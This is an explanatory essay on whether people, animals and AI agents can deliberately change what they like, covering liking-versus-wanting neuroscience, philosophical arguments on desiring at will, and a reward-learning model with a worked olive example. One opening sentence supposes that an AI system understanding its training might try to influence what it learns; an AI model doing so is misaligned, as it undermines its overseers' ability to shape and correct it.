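# Deliberately changing what one likes: evidence from people, animals and AI agents

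## What it would mean to will oneself to like something

Deliberately changing what one likes means trying to alter what one enjoys or dislikes, as when an adult sets out to acquire a taste for black coffee or a smoker tries to stop enjoying cigarettes. In *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding*, first published in 1690, the English philosopher John Locke asked whether a person can change the pleasantness or unpleasantness that accompanies an action. He thought that people plainly can in many cases, but that they neglect this power so badly that the claim might seem a paradox to them. Psychologists and neuroscientists have since run experiments on parts of the question. It also comes up in AI research, because many AI systems learn what to pursue from a reward signal, and a system that understood its own training might try to influence what it learns.

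### Ruth and the olives

Suppose a woman called Ruth has disliked olives since childhood, finding them bitter and oily. She has married into a family that serves them at every meal. She believes they are good for her, and she would rather enjoy them than keep hiding them under her bread.

If Ruth says that she wants to "get into" olives, she could mean any of several changes. Liking is the pleasure or displeasure she feels when an olive is in her mouth. Wanting is the urge to eat one, and it can rise or fall without any change in liking. Judging olives good is a belief, which Ruth already holds. Choosing is taking an olive and eating it. Everyday English doesn't distinguish these clearly because they usually agree, but Ruth could eat three olives a day for a year out of politeness and dislike every one.

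The word "desire" does not help much here, because philosophers disagree about which of these things it names. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) describes several rival theories. On the most widely held one, to desire something is to be disposed to do whatever one believes will bring it about, so polite Ruth desires to eat olives. On another, to desire something is to be disposed to take pleasure in it, so she probably does not. A third equates desiring a thing with believing it good, so Ruth desired olives before she reached for one. Because these theories disagree about the same person, it is safer to ask separately about her pleasure, the pull she feels and her choices.

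*The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) reviews the best-known evidence that liking and wanting are separate in the brain, which comes from the neuroscientist Kent Berridge and colleagues. Rats, like human infants, lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones. After a toxin had removed 98–99% of the dopamine (a chemical messenger) from two reward-related brain regions, rats never voluntarily ate or drank, yet they still showed normal signs of enjoyment when they had a sweet solution in their mouths. Stimulating the dopamine system in other rats made them pursue food harder but not enjoy it more. People with Parkinson's disease, which depletes dopamine, give normal ratings to sugar and milkshakes even when they feel apathetic about getting them.

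*Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, a 2025 paper that sets out Edmund Rolls's theory, questions so clean a split between liking and wanting, calling the dissociation "apparent". In Rolls's account, the same goal, specified by genes or by learning, produces both the effort to get a reward and the feeling on receiving it. A common origin would explain why liking and wanting normally agree, but it does not by itself explain a rat that enjoys sugar and never goes to get it.

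### Wanting to want

Ruth's wish concerns her own mind. *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (Frankfurt, 1971) introduced the term second-order desire for a desire to have, or not to have, another desire. Frankfurt's main illustration is the unwilling addict, who wants to take a drug and also wants to refrain. The addict takes sides in this conflict, because he wants to act on the desire to refrain. He tries everything he can think of, but the craving is too strong each time. Frankfurt contrasts him with an addict who has the same cravings and may have the same conflict, but who never considers which desire he would prefer to act on.

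A less familiar example in the same essay is closer to Ruth's case. A physician who treats addicts wants to want the drug so that he can learn what craving feels like, but he does not want to take it. He might even make sure he could not get it. A person can thus have a second-order desire without the first-order desire it is about, just as Ruth can wish she liked olives without being drawn to them at all.

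The unwilling addict also shows that having a second-order desire, however sincere and long-standing, does not fulfil it. Frankfurt's concept covers only part of what Ruth is after, since he discusses only what people want. Suppose she woke up tomorrow with a strong pull towards olives but found them as nasty as before. Her second-order desire to want them would be fulfilled, but she would be worse off than before.

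### Deciding, and doing something else

Direct control means doing something simply by deciding to, as when a person raises an arm. Indirect control means changing a state by doing something else that causes the change. Nobody can raise their pulse to 120 just by deciding to, but most people can do it by running upstairs. Some philosophers argue that direct control over desire is impossible in principle. Even if they are right, people can still control desire indirectly, and nearly everything Ruth might try is indirect.

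She could eat one olive every evening, or eat them only when she is very hungry. She could also practise reappraisal without eating any, which means deliberately thinking about a thing differently in order to feel differently about it. She might think of the bitterness as grown-up and interesting, as people do with coffee. This would still be indirect control, even though it involves only thinking, because the thinking is a means that may or may not have the effect she hopes for.

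Locke wrote that "due consideration" is enough to change what a person likes in some cases, and "practice, application, and custom in most". In his example, someone indifferent to bread or tobacco has reason to try them if they seem useful to health, and use then makes them pleasant. He also noticed that thought and practice tend to change different things. Keeping an action's purpose in mind makes it somewhat more pleasant, enough to help a patient swallow a foul medicine, but the pleasure of the action itself grows best by repetition.

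A modern version of that observation uses the term valence, meaning how good or bad a thought or plan seems at the moment the agent considers it. In the introduction to the *Valence series*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes proposes that the brain computes this signal for every thought, keeping thoughts with positive valence and replacing those with negative valence. Someone who is cold goes upstairs for a sweater without enjoying the stairs, because the thought "I'm getting a sweater" includes the warmth to come. Byrnes adds that the same activity can have different valences depending on how a person thinks about it. The thought "I'm joining in with the family" may appeal to Ruth even if "I'm about to put something bitter in my mouth" repels her. By holding on to the more appealing thought, she can get herself to eat an olive within seconds, but that doesn't settle how she will feel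 when she bites into it.

### How reward changes what an agent values

Reinforcement learning is the theory of how an agent, whether animal or machine, can learn from reward which things and actions are worth pursuing. Reward is the signal that starts the learning. Innate circuits determine what produces reward in an animal, such as food when it is hungry, and a designer determines what produces it in a machine. Learned value is the agent's stored estimate of how much reward a thing or plan will bring.

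Ruth's learned value for olives is low. Suppose she eats some at dinner and gets more reward than that value predicted. The difference between the actual and predicted reward is the prediction error, which drives learning. A larger reward than predicted raises the learned value, a smaller one lowers it, and one that matches the prediction leaves it unchanged. There is substantial evidence that some dopamine neurons carry this error signal. But dinner also included wine, fresh bread and a good story from her father-in-law. Credit assignment is the process that determines which parts of the dinner have their learned values changed, so if the wine is credited, Ruth will look forward to the wine.

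Delay makes credit assignment harder, and the delay is severe for food because the body can't register a food's nutritional value until it has digested it. Dayan (2022), in *"Liking" as an early and editable draft of long-run affective value*, suggests that liking exists to address this problem. The pleasure of a taste gives the animal an immediate guess at the food's eventual value, so it can learn before digestion. The guess is usually good, but when it is wrong, the animal's valuation of the food should eventually come to match the food's nutritional value.

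In Dayan's simulations, the guess stays as it was, while the learned value shifts until the two together match the food's long-run worth. If Ruth learned only in this way, she could come to seek out olives while they tasted as unpleasant as ever. In real animals, the liking itself can also change, at least for the worse. Robinson and Berridge describe rats with almost no dopamine left, and almost no wanting, that could still learn to gape at a sweet taste they had formerly enjoyed, after training designed to create an aversion to it.

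### Four tests for the evidence

People who say they have learned to like something may have changed in any of several ways, and so may the subjects of an experiment. Four tests help tell these changes apart.

| Test | Question | What would answer it in Ruth's case |
|---|---|---|
| Pleasure | Does the liking itself change? | An olive in her mouth tastes better than it used to |
| Pull | Does the wanting change? | The sight of the bowl draws her, where it used to leave her cold |
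| Persistence | Does the change outlast the effort to produce it? | It is still there on a day when she is not trying |
| Source | Did thought do it, or new experience that she arranged? | A comparison with someone who ate the same olives without the mental effort |

Pleasure is the hardest of the four to measure. In animals, the amount eaten is a poor guide because voluntary eating depends on motivation as well as enjoyment, so *Lateral hypothalamus, nucleus accumbens, and ventral pallidum roles in eating and hunger* favours facial reactions to tastes that experimenters deliver straight into the mouth. Drugs that block dopamine leave rats' facial reactions to sweetness unchanged. However, *Dopamine, activation of ingestion and evaluation of response efficacy* (2024) describes experiments in which one such drug shortened rats' bursts of licking, much as watering down the sugar does, which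 suggests that the drug blunted their pleasure. Defenders of the facial measure can reply that a rat at a drinking spout also has to be motivated to drink. The dispute is unresolved, so the reliability of a claim about an animal's pleasure depends on the measure used.

People can say what they enjoy, but their answers can be hard to interpret. Tiihonen, Jacobsen and colleagues (2022), in *I know what I like when I see it*, argue that "liking" and "pleasantness" are distinct even in people's initial responses to pictures and sounds, so the wording of a rating scale may matter. The timing of the question also matters. Economists who study the brain distinguish the pleasure of an experience from the pleasure a person predicts or remembers. If Ruth fills in a questionnaire about olives at her desk, she is predicting or remembering how much she enjoys them. Only a rating she gives while eating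 an olive bears on liking as defined here.

Evidence that people feel a pull towards something does not show that they enjoy it. In one experiment that Robinson and Berridge recount, cocaine users could press one button for a very low dose of cocaine or another for salt water. They said that both buttons were worthless and delivered placebo, but they pressed the cocaine button more. They favoured the cocaine without knowing it and without any pleasure they could report. If a study finds only that people pick the olives more often after some exercise, it has shown a change in choice, which could come from a stronger pull, better taste, politeness or a wish to please the experimenter. Stated intentions are not much better evidence. *The neurophysiological Behavioral Perspective Model of consumer choice* distinguishes a goal that a person can put into words from the urge that a cue sets off.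 Ruth could sincerely say that she wants to eat olives tonight and feel no urge to eat them when the bowl comes round.

Testing whether a change persists requires measuring it after the effort has stopped. Ruth might manage to enjoy an olive while picturing a terrace in Greece, then find the next day's olive as bitter as ever. An experiment that measured her enjoyment only while she pictured the terrace could not distinguish this temporary effect from a lasting change. A lasting change also need not be a change in pleasure. Repeated drug use can leave the dopamine system over-responsive for months or years after a person quits, and according to Robinson and Berridge this amplifies wanting without increasing liking. The drug can therefore keep a stronger pull on people who may no longer expect to enjoy it much.

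The question of source is the easiest to overlook, because effort and exposure nearly always occur together. If Ruth does a mental exercise before eating an olive each evening and likes olives after a month, she has also eaten thirty olives. She might have come to like them just as much by eating them while reading the newspaper. Studies that use imagination alone avoid this problem. In *Learning from imagined experiences via an endogenous prediction error* (2025), participants gave certain people higher liking ratings after only imagining encounters with them. The ratings were taken before and after one task, so they don't show whether the change lasted.

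If eating the thirty olives is what changed Ruth's taste, she has still succeeded. She planned to change her own taste and the plan worked, which is the kind of power Locke claimed people have in most cases. But her success would then depend on having olives to eat, and it would give no reason to think she could have come to like them by reflection before the first bite.

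## Philosophical arguments about desiring at will

Most philosophers assume that nobody can acquire a desire simply by deciding to have it, but they disagree about why. The inability might be a limit of human psychology, like the inability to see ultraviolet light, in which case some other creature might not share it. Or the nature of desire might make desiring at will impossible for every possible agent. Only the second claim would settle the question without experiments, and its defenders usually start from a similar claim about belief.

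### Deciding to believe

In "Deciding to Believe" (1973), the English philosopher Bernard Williams compared believing with blushing. People can't blush by deciding to, but we can easily imagine someone who could. Williams held, however, that nobody could possibly believe at will, because beliefs "aim at truth". *Doxastic Voluntarism, Pt. 1* (2011), a set of notes for a Harvard course, separates two arguments in Williams's main passage.

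One argument against believing at will concerns the time before the belief is acquired. Suppose Ruth could make herself believe that olives prevent heart disease, whether or not they do. She would know that she was choosing this state without regard to its truth. But a belief is supposed to represent how things are, so it is unclear that she could seriously think of the state as a belief. The other argument concerns the time afterwards. Ruth would have to believe that olives prevent heart disease while knowing that she had acquired this belief regardless of its truth. Williams thought that nobody could do both. Ruth could therefore never know, of any belief she held, that she had acquired it at will, although a person with this ability ought to be able to know that she has it.

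The course notes include an objection to that last step. People know that they forget things, even though nobody can know that she has forgotten a particular fact while she still forgets it. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett's counterexample also depends on forgetting. He imagined a community, Credam, whose members occasionally will themselves to believe something for which they already have some evidence, and then forget how they came to believe it. Each member knows that this happens but can never identify a current case. In *Controlling Attitudes*, Hieronymi (2004) accepts that Credam defeats Williams's argument as he stated it, but she agrees with his conclusion and defends it differently.

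Williams's argument does not apply to liking, even if it works for belief. If Ruth decided on Monday to like olives and enjoyed one on Tuesday as a result, remembering that her decision caused the enjoyment would give her no reason to doubt it. Pleasure in a taste is neither true nor false, so its origin can't discredit it in the way Williams describes. An argument against desiring at will needs a standard other than truth that applies to desire as truth applies to belief.

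### Millgram's pill

The philosopher Elijah Millgram proposed a candidate in *Practical Induction* (1997), which argues against instrumentalism, the view that practical reasoning starts from a person's desires, which need no support themselves, and works out how to satisfy them. In a summary in *Preferences*, edited by Fehige and Wessels (1998), Millgram writes that people cannot normally acquire desires just by deciding to, and that this is not an accident of psychology. Shemmer (2005), in *Instrumentalism and Desiring at Will*, treats the argument as a reductio, which assumes that desiring at will is possible and derives an absurdity. In Ruth's case, it would run as follows.

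1. The reasoning that a state supports is part of what makes it a desire. If Ruth desires olives, she takes it that, other things being equal, she should try to get some.
2. Suppose a pill can produce any desire its user chooses. This sets aside every question about psychological mechanisms.
3. Ruth takes the pill to acquire a desire for olives for their own sake. She knows that the olives are just as they were, and that she is drawn to them only because of the pill.
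4. She therefore sees nothing in the olives that would justify going after them, and thinks it would be crazy to act on what the pill has given her.
5. A state that she refuses to reason from is not a desire, whatever it feels like. The pill has failed to do what step 2 supposed it could do.

Millgram concludes that a desire must come with commitments about what supports it, which he calls "backward-directed inferential commitments" (quoted in Buckareff's review, *Elijah Millgram, Practical Induction*). The support comes from experience, especially pleasure, which Millgram regards as the best guide to what is desirable. A drinker who has enjoyed many pints of Guinness concludes that Guinness is worth drinking, much as someone who has seen many white swans concludes that swans are white. Second-order desires can't replace this support. Ruth's wish to want olives is a fact about Ruth and gives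 her no evidence that olives are worth wanting.

Shemmer rejects step 4. He argues that we can't say whether acting on the state the pill produces would be crazy until we know what that state is. If it is a real desire, the instrumentalist holds that it gives Ruth a reason to act. If it isn't, the pill has failed, and even the failure of every pill would not show that people lack their own mechanism for creating desires. Shemmer treats desiring at will as a kind of action, and suggests that people seldom do it partly because they seldom have good reason to. That may explain why nobody takes up a passion for counting paper clips, but it does not explain Ruth's case. She has good reasons for wanting to want olives, and would presumably have used the ability years ago if she had it.

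Shemmer's earlier paper, *Desiring at will and humeanism in practical reason* (2004), argues that the usual assumption that people cannot desire at will has little support. It bases an argument for the ability on a puzzle from the Scottish philosopher David Hume. Two farmers have crops that ripen on different days, and both would gain by helping each other. But the farmer whose crop ripens first will have no reason to return the favour once his own corn is in, so the other declines to help and both lose. The problem arises only if the farmers cannot choose their desires, because a farmer who could give himself a desire to repay help would save both harvests. This shows that the ability would be useful, but not that anyone has it.

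A related dispute is whether a deliberately created desire would give a person any reason to act once they had it. The British philosophers Jonathan Dancy and Derek Parfit argued independently that a desire gives no reason for keeping it, that a desire nobody has reason to keep gives no reason to pursue its object, and hence that no desire by itself gives anyone a reason to act. Shemmer (2013), in *Self-Governance, Reasons and Self-Determination*, accepts the second step, because otherwise people could rationally get rid of a reason to act by willing away the desire behind it, and he thinks reasons can't rationally be wished away. He denies the first step, arguing that when a person endorses a desire by adopting a policy of treating it as a reason, the desire does give some reason for keeping it. On this account, Ruth's desire could give her a reason to act however it began. But it can't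 give her a reason to acquire it before she has it, so the reasons for acquiring it must come from her health and her in-laws.

Millgram's argument depends on treating desires as premises in reasoning, but wanting in the sense of a felt pull need not be a premise. The cocaine users who kept pressing a button they called worthless were not reasoning from a desire they endorsed. The rats that pursued food harder after dopamine stimulation had in effect taken Millgram's pill. Ruth could likewise feel a strong pull towards the bowl and think it silly. If the argument is sound, such a pull would not count as a full-blooded desire, but the argument doesn't show that the pull can't be produced.

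### From wanting broccoli to liking it

The American philosopher Sydney Shoemaker replied to Millgram with an example about taste. If a person could change at will whether she likes broccoli, he argued, nothing would stop her from changing at will whether she wants to eat it. The impossibility of desiring at will would then be a fact about people rather than part of the nature of desire.

Shemmer objects that this concedes Millgram's main point. In Shoemaker's example, the new desire is rational only because broccoli now tastes good, so the desire still depends on something outside itself. Shemmer also thinks broccoli is a misleading example, because someone who wants it for its taste wants it partly as a means to pleasure. The dispute is about things that people want for no further reason.

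But the misleading case is the relevant one for the olives. Ruth would be content to want olives because they tasted good. If she could make them taste good by deciding to, her desire would have the support that Millgram requires, and his argument doesn't rule out her changing the taste. Steps 1 and 5 depend on the reasoning that a desire supports, but enjoying an olive doesn't commit Ruth to any conclusion, and she would still enjoy it if she thought her enjoyment was no guide to anything.

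Millgram could answer that pleasure matters to reasoning as evidence, and that a person who produces her own pleasure has tampered with the evidence, like someone who warms a thermometer in her hand before reading the room's temperature. That worry is fair for someone who wants to know whether olives were worth eating all along. But Ruth wants to enjoy her dinner, and she gets what she wants if she enjoys it, even if she produced the pleasure herself.

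In *Pleasure in Practical Reasoning* (1993), Millgram also separates pleasure from sensation. Elation may come with light-headedness on one occasion, butterflies in the stomach on another and no particular sensation on a third. If pleasure is separate from sensation, Ruth could come to enjoy olives even if they tasted just as bitter to her as before, as many people enjoy coffee but still find it bitter.

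Parfit takes a more radical view of liking in *On What Matters* (2011), where he holds that liking or disliking a sensation is not a response to reasons. If Ruth dislikes the taste of olives and her husband loves it, neither of them is making a mistake. He thinks reasons do apply to what people want, including what they want to like. Ruth therefore has reasons to want to enjoy olives, but no reason to enjoy them.

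On Parfit's view, there is no argument for liking olives, so Ruth can't hope to find one. But the view also removes one obstacle to liking them at will. It is hard to believe something at will because belief has a standard, truth, that a willed belief would ignore. If liking has no such standard, a willed liking wouldn't violate one. Parfit's view is also compatible with thoughts causing changes in liking. Suppose Ruth reads that the bitterness she dislikes is a mark of good oil, and the next olive tastes better. The information hasn't shown that her dislike was an error, but it may have changed the dislike. Parfit's claim is about reasons, so it doesn't settle whether information can cause such a change.

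### Reconsidering an attitude and managing it

Hieronymi's defence of Williams's conclusion gives a more exact account of the ways people control their own minds. She starts from the idea that a reason is a consideration that bears on some question. Suppose your life depends on giving convincing testimony that the butler is innocent, and you are a terrible liar. You have an excellent reason for believing him innocent, but it bears on whether the belief would be good to have, not on whether he did it. If the reason convinces you, you come to believe that it would be good to believe him innocent, but this doesn't make you believe that he is.

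People exercise what Hieronymi calls evaluative control when they change an attitude by answering the question it embodies. Someone who learns that she must drive to the airport at rush hour reconsiders how long the journey will take, and in answering that question she changes her belief. People have managerial control over cars and coffee cups, and they can exercise it over their own minds too. Someone who can't sleep for worrying whether her friends got home through a storm wants to believe that they did, so she telephones them. If they answer, she has used managerial control to bring about the belief by finding evidence for it.

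Hieronymi argues that no one can believe at will, because that would require believing something for the sake of the belief's benefits without acting on oneself to produce the belief. Considering the benefits can only produce an attitude about the belief, such as an intention to acquire it, and carrying out that intention always means acting on oneself. Speed makes no difference, since cooking dinner is voluntary even though it takes many steps. The people of Credam, who can believe in an instant, are still acting on themselves, only very efficiently. In *Believing at Will*, Hieronymi compares being unable to believe at will to being unable to draw a square circle, which doesn't show a lack of artistic skill.

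More surprisingly, she finds the same limit in intention. A government might think that intending to retaliate would deter attackers, yet see no reason to actually retaliate. Deciding that the intention would be useful does not produce it. The government would have to give itself a reason to retaliate, for instance by rigging its bombs to explode at home unless it launched them at the attacker. McHugh's *Attitudinal Control* concludes from such parallels that revising attitudes directly for reasons is a form of control in its own right, and in important respects more fundamental than voluntary control over actions.

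Hieronymi writes about belief and intention, but her distinction also applies well to Ruth's options. Ruth can reconsider whether olives are good for her and whether to eat one tonight, and in answering she changes her belief or forms her intention. Reconsidering may also change some of what she wants. In the *Preferences* volume, the American philosopher Richard Brandt lists ways reflection can show that a preference rests on a mistake, such as a false belief or a generalisation from an abnormal case. If Ruth's reluctance to eat olives comes from one rancid jar at a childhood picnic, realising this might weaken it.

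Liking the taste of olives is different because, if Parfit is right, there is no question whose answer would amount to liking them. Ruth can conclude that olives are nutritious, traditional and admired by people of good judgement, and still find them disgusting without contradicting herself. She therefore can't use evaluative control to like them, and has to manage her liking indirectly.

Hieronymi's proof works for belief because a belief embodies an answer to a question. Liking embodies no such answer, so the proof does not show that liking at will is conceptually impossible. In this respect liking resembles blushing, Williams's example of something people merely happen to be unable to do at will. The Harvard notes raise a doubt about whether someone who could redden her cheeks regardless of embarrassment would really be blushing. A similar doubt applies to Ruth. If she could make herself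 feel pleasure whatever was in her mouth, she might enjoy herself while eating an olive without enjoying the olive. A test of willed liking would have to check that the pleasure depended on the food.

### Imagining an olive

Uku Tooming, a philosopher at the University of Tartu, disputes the common view that desires simply happen to people. He argues that people shape their desires by controlling how they imagine the objects, and cites evidence that imagining can strengthen or weaken existing desires. He claims only partial control, because imagining an object affects the desire for it only to the extent that the object appears appealing in imagination. In *How to keep up good appearances*, Tooming (2021) gives imagination an even larger role. He proposes that the favourable view of an object involved in desiring it is itself a kind of imagining, rather than a judgement or something like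 a perception.

This limit matters a good deal when a person dislikes the thing they are trying to desire. Someone who fairly likes olives can dwell on their saltiness and want them more. Ruth, who dislikes olives, can picture the terrace, the warm evening and her mother-in-law's approval, and all of these may appeal to her. But when she imagines the taste, she can draw only on olives she has eaten before. If she imagined olives that taste of almonds, she would be cultivating a desire for something other than the olives in the bowl. She can best focus on whatever she doesn't mind about real olives, perhaps the salt or the firmness. If she minds everything about them, she can use her imagination only to make the occasion more appealing.

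In *A Hedonic Theory of Desire*, Smithies defines desiring something as being disposed to take pleasure in it when one imagines it. This definition makes the difficulty of desiring at will clearer. If Ruth works hard to imagine a pleasant scene around an olive, she has enjoyed a daydream, but she would have acquired a desire for olives only if they had become pleasant to imagine without her constructing such a scene.

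People also use imagination to find out whether they would like an option, and this use competes with the previous one. Vogt (2026), in *Deliberative Imagination*, calls such exercises "Imagination Tests". *Desire's Own Reasons* gives some reason to trust them. It holds that a desire meets its own standard of correctness when getting the object would also satisfy the person who has the desire, and that experience and imagination can regulate desires by this standard. If so, desires can be correct or incorrect, much as beliefs can be true or false, and Ruth's indifference to olives is correct for as long as she dislikes eating them. She might come to want an olive by imagining the terrace and leaving out the taste, but she would no longer be testing whether she would enjoy it, and would find that out when she took a bite.

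### Roundabout ways

The remaining methods require planning. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster distinguished deliberate character planning from what happens to the fox in Aesop's fable, who can't reach the grapes and decides that they are sour. The fox's preference changes through a causal process he neither chose nor noticed, whereas a character planner sets out to change what she wants. Elster added that people like the fox tend to devalue what they can't have, while planners tend to learn to appreciate what they can. Ruth, faced with olives at every meal, would be planning if she looked for their merits, and closer to the fox if she found herself thinking that the cheese she used to enjoy at home had never been much good.

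Elster also thought that people can't bring about some states by aiming at them directly. Someone who tries hard to fall asleep stays awake because of the trying, and someone who tries to be spontaneous can't be. Such states are by-products of doing something else, and enjoyment may partly be one of them. If Ruth chews each olive while checking whether she likes it yet, the checking may crowd out any pleasure, and she might do better to eat it during a good conversation. Planning can still help, just as an insomniac can take a walk or a sleeping pill, but Elster's point suggests that a good plan would give Ruth something other than her own enjoyment to attend to while she eats.

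In *Aspiration* (2018), the American philosopher Agnes Callard asks instead how a person can rationally work towards valuing something whose value she can't yet see. Her examples include a student who takes a music class to appreciate classical music. The student doesn't hear what music lovers hear, so it can't motivate her, and if she listens only to get a good grade, she isn't trying to appreciate music. Callard answers that an aspirant acts on a provisional kind of reason, which she calls proleptic. The student knows that her grasp of music's value is defective and expects to understand it better later. She learns to value music through months of listening rather than through any single decision.

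If Ruth only wants peace at dinner, she already fully understands her goal and is not aspiring in Callard's sense. She would be aspiring if she suspected that her in-laws taste something in olives that she is missing, and she wanted to taste it too. On Callard's account that effort is rational, but it may still fail. Some students finish the music class bored, even though their reasons for taking it had the same structure as those of students who came to love Schubert.

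None of these arguments settles how much thinking can change a taste. If liking does not respond to reasons, only measurement can show whether thinking of bitterness as interesting makes an olive more pleasant to eat, and whether the effect lasts until the next evening. Tooming's limit implies that imagining should increase liking more for foods that people already find mildly appealing than for foods that disgust them. If Elster is right about by-products, people who eat a disliked food while trying to enjoy it should end up liking it no more, and perhaps less, than people who eat the same amount while thinking about something else.

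## How a reward-learning brain could allow or block the change

A theory of how brains learn what to value can predict which of Ruth's methods should work. The theory most relevant to her problem comes from Steven Byrnes, who proposed that every thought has a valence. He studies the brain to predict the wants of a brain-like agent, a hypothetical AI that learns and plans from reward on the same principles as people do. He says that someone who hates a thing can't directly will himself to like it, but can probably come to like it by thinking the right thoughts at the right time.

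### How a thought gets its score

Suppose the bowl of olives comes round and Ruth thinks, "I'm going to eat one of those." In Byrnes's model, her cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, generates this thought. He uses "thought" to mean whatever a person is seeing, remembering or planning at a given moment. Her senses limit which thoughts she can have, so she can imagine that the bowl holds cherries but can't see cherries in it.

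Learned predictors then score the thought. Byrnes places most of them beneath the cortex and supposes that there are hundreds or thousands, each predicting one signal, such as whether Ruth is about to salivate, get goosebumps or cry. The most important one here predicts the thought's valence. That prediction is the thought's learned value, and Ruth's is low after a lifetime of disliking olives.

The scores go to innate circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem. These circuits have no concept of an olive or a mother-in-law, but they can respond to a standard set of scores. They also receive other signals, including those for pain and hunger and direct input from the taste buds. They can either use the valence guess as the thought's actual valence or override it with a different value. If the result is negative, another thought replaces this one and Ruth's hand stays in her lap.

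The signal that sets a thought's valence also trains the predictor. In *The “long-term predictor”, and TD learning*, last revised in 2024, Byrnes explains why accepting and overriding have different effects. After an override, the value that comes back differs from the predictor's guess, and the predictor learns from that error. After an acceptance, the predictor's own guess comes back as the correct answer, so there is no error to learn from. In the earlier example of the person who climbs the stairs to fetch a sweater, the innate circuits have no evidence of warmth for thirty seconds, so they accept the positive guess and the person keeps climbing. When the sweater goes on, the circuits detect the warmth and override the guess. The idea of getting the sweater has been in mind the whole time, so its learned value can change in one step.

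Byrnes also applies the model to psychiatrist David Burns's story of losing his fear of heights at school. A teacher had him stand at the top of a twelve-foot ladder. Burns asked whether he should say, do or think anything to make the fear go away, and the teacher told him just to stand there. He was terrified for more than ten minutes before the fear suddenly vanished, and he went on to love working up ladders. Byrnes suggests that Burns's predictors kept signaling fear until an innate circuit overrode them because nothing was happening, and that the resulting error retrained them. He admits that this feels like "speculation piled on top of speculation". A more familiar explanation is that Burns expected something terrible to happen and it didn't. Both accounts imply that he had to be on the ladder to lose the fear but didn't have to think in any special way.

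Little of this model has strong support apart from the prediction error in dopamine neurons. Byrnes hypothesizes that the brain has a system that learns and a system that mostly doesn't, connected by a large bank of predictors. A sympathetic essay in the magazine Asterisk describes the theory as "far from validated in its details" but lists findings that fit it. A 2023 study of the mouse brain found a disproportionate share of its cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, where the model puts most of the innate machinery. Fruit flies have about twenty kinds of dopamine neuron, which send signals to different compartments of a learning centre, much as separate predictors would require. None of these findings shows whether a person can retrain a predictor by thinking. Byrnes says he has no decisive proof of the bank of predictors. In *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment*,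 where he applies the model to an experiment on rats and salt, he says he won't particularly try to convince readers that his framework is right and others are wrong.

### Which thought gets the credit

When something good happens at dinner, Ruth's brain could credit it to many things. Byrnes proposes, as a first approximation, that the brain credits whatever thought is active at that moment. For example, when he got his first smartphone, he took it out only because he wanted to check Twitter. After many repetitions, reaching for the phone had acquired a value of its own, and he would find himself doing it without knowing why.

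The rule depends heavily on timing. Suppose a stranger punches someone in the back while he is thinking about last night's television. If his brain linked the pain to that thought, he would wince whenever he remembered the programme. Byrnes thinks the brain mostly avoids this because the pain takes over the person's thoughts before the learning happens. Nausea, by contrast, creates an aversion to tastes from a few hours earlier. Byrnes cites molecular evidence that neurons representing a taste stay marked for several hours after they fire, which would let learning triggered by nausea act on them.

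A predictor's wiring also limits what it can learn. Rats easily learn to freeze at a sound that comes before a shock, and to feel sick at a taste that comes before nausea, but they don't easily learn to freeze at a taste or feel sick at a sound. Byrnes's tentative explanation is that the predictor of nausea receives information about tastes but not about sights and sounds. If the predictors behind Ruth's disgust have similar wiring, her reflections on Mediterranean culture can't reach them, even if they change how she feels about the meal.

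### The olives in numbers

Byrnes describes the learning in words, but the simplest textbook rule expresses it well:

V ← V + α(r − V)

V is the learned value of eating olives, r is the reward received, and r − V is the prediction error. The learning rate, α, is the fraction of the error that the learner corrects each time. All numbers here are invented. Ruth starts with V = −4, and α is 0.2.

One afternoon at her desk, she wishes that she liked olives. The innate circuits have no olive in her mouth or anything else to respond to, so they use the score as it is. That makes r equal to V, so the error is zero and V stays at −4, however many times she repeats the wish.

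This conclusion assumes that the brain treats an absence of reward as no information. If it instead counted each bout of thinking as a completed event worth zero, r would be 0 and V would move from −4 to −3.2 and then to −2.56. Ruth could then reduce her dislike to near indifference just by thinking about olives, although she could never make V positive. In Byrnes's model, the brain counts thinking this way only if an innate circuit issues an override, as he supposes one did on the ladder.

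Now suppose Ruth eats olives at dinners where the company and conversation more than make up for the bitterness, so the whole experience is worth +2. The middle column of the table shows how V changes over five such tastings. The right-hand column shows how it changes if she then eats five plain olives by herself and they still yield −4.

| Tasting | V after olives with good company (r = +2) | V after plain olives that follow (r = −4) |
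|---|---|---|
| Start | −4.00 | +0.03 |
| 1 | −2.80 | −0.77 |
| 2 | −1.84 | −1.42 |
| 3 | −1.07 | −1.93 |
| 4 | −0.46 | −2.35 |
| 5 | +0.03 | −2.68 |

V crosses zero at the fifth tasting, and from then on the thought of an olive appeals to Ruth slightly. The first plain olive makes it unappealing again. Many more good dinners would delay this by at most one olive, because even if V had reached +2, it would fall to +0.8 after one plain olive and to −0.16 after two. If the innate circuits averaged their own value with the existing guess, which Byrnes thinks may be more realistic than a pure override, V would take eleven tastings to cross zero instead of five, but it would still approach +2.

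So under this rule, the change lasts only while the rewards that produced it continue. A lasting change requires more reward from the olive itself, and the rule doesn't describe how that could happen. Innate circuits do respond to the state of the body, so an olive could yield more reward when Ruth is very hungry, but that effect should end with the meal.

The two numbers also correspond to different things Ruth might mean by liking olives. V is how good the thought of eating an olive seems, while r includes what she feels when the olive is in her mouth. Byrnes uses "like" mainly for the appeal of a thought, so in his sense nobody can like or dislike something they have no concept of, even if they would enjoy it if they tried it. His claim that people can probably make themselves like a hated thing is therefore mostly about V, and it could be true of Ruth even if olives never tasted better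 to her.

The table also assumes that the olive gets credit for the good dinner, but it might not. Suppose Ruth has long expected these family dinners to be worth +6. In a standard extension of the rule, the learner adds up the predictions for everything present, here 6 − 4 = +2. The dinner delivers exactly +2, so there is no prediction error and the olive stays at −4 indefinitely. Psychologists call a similar effect blocking, and Byrnes describes it as "finders keepers", because whatever already predicts a reward well keeps the credit for it. If he is right, Ruth should eat olives on evenings that turn out better than she expected, because eating them at dinners she already expects to enjoy will do little to change how much she likes them.

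### The right thoughts at the right time

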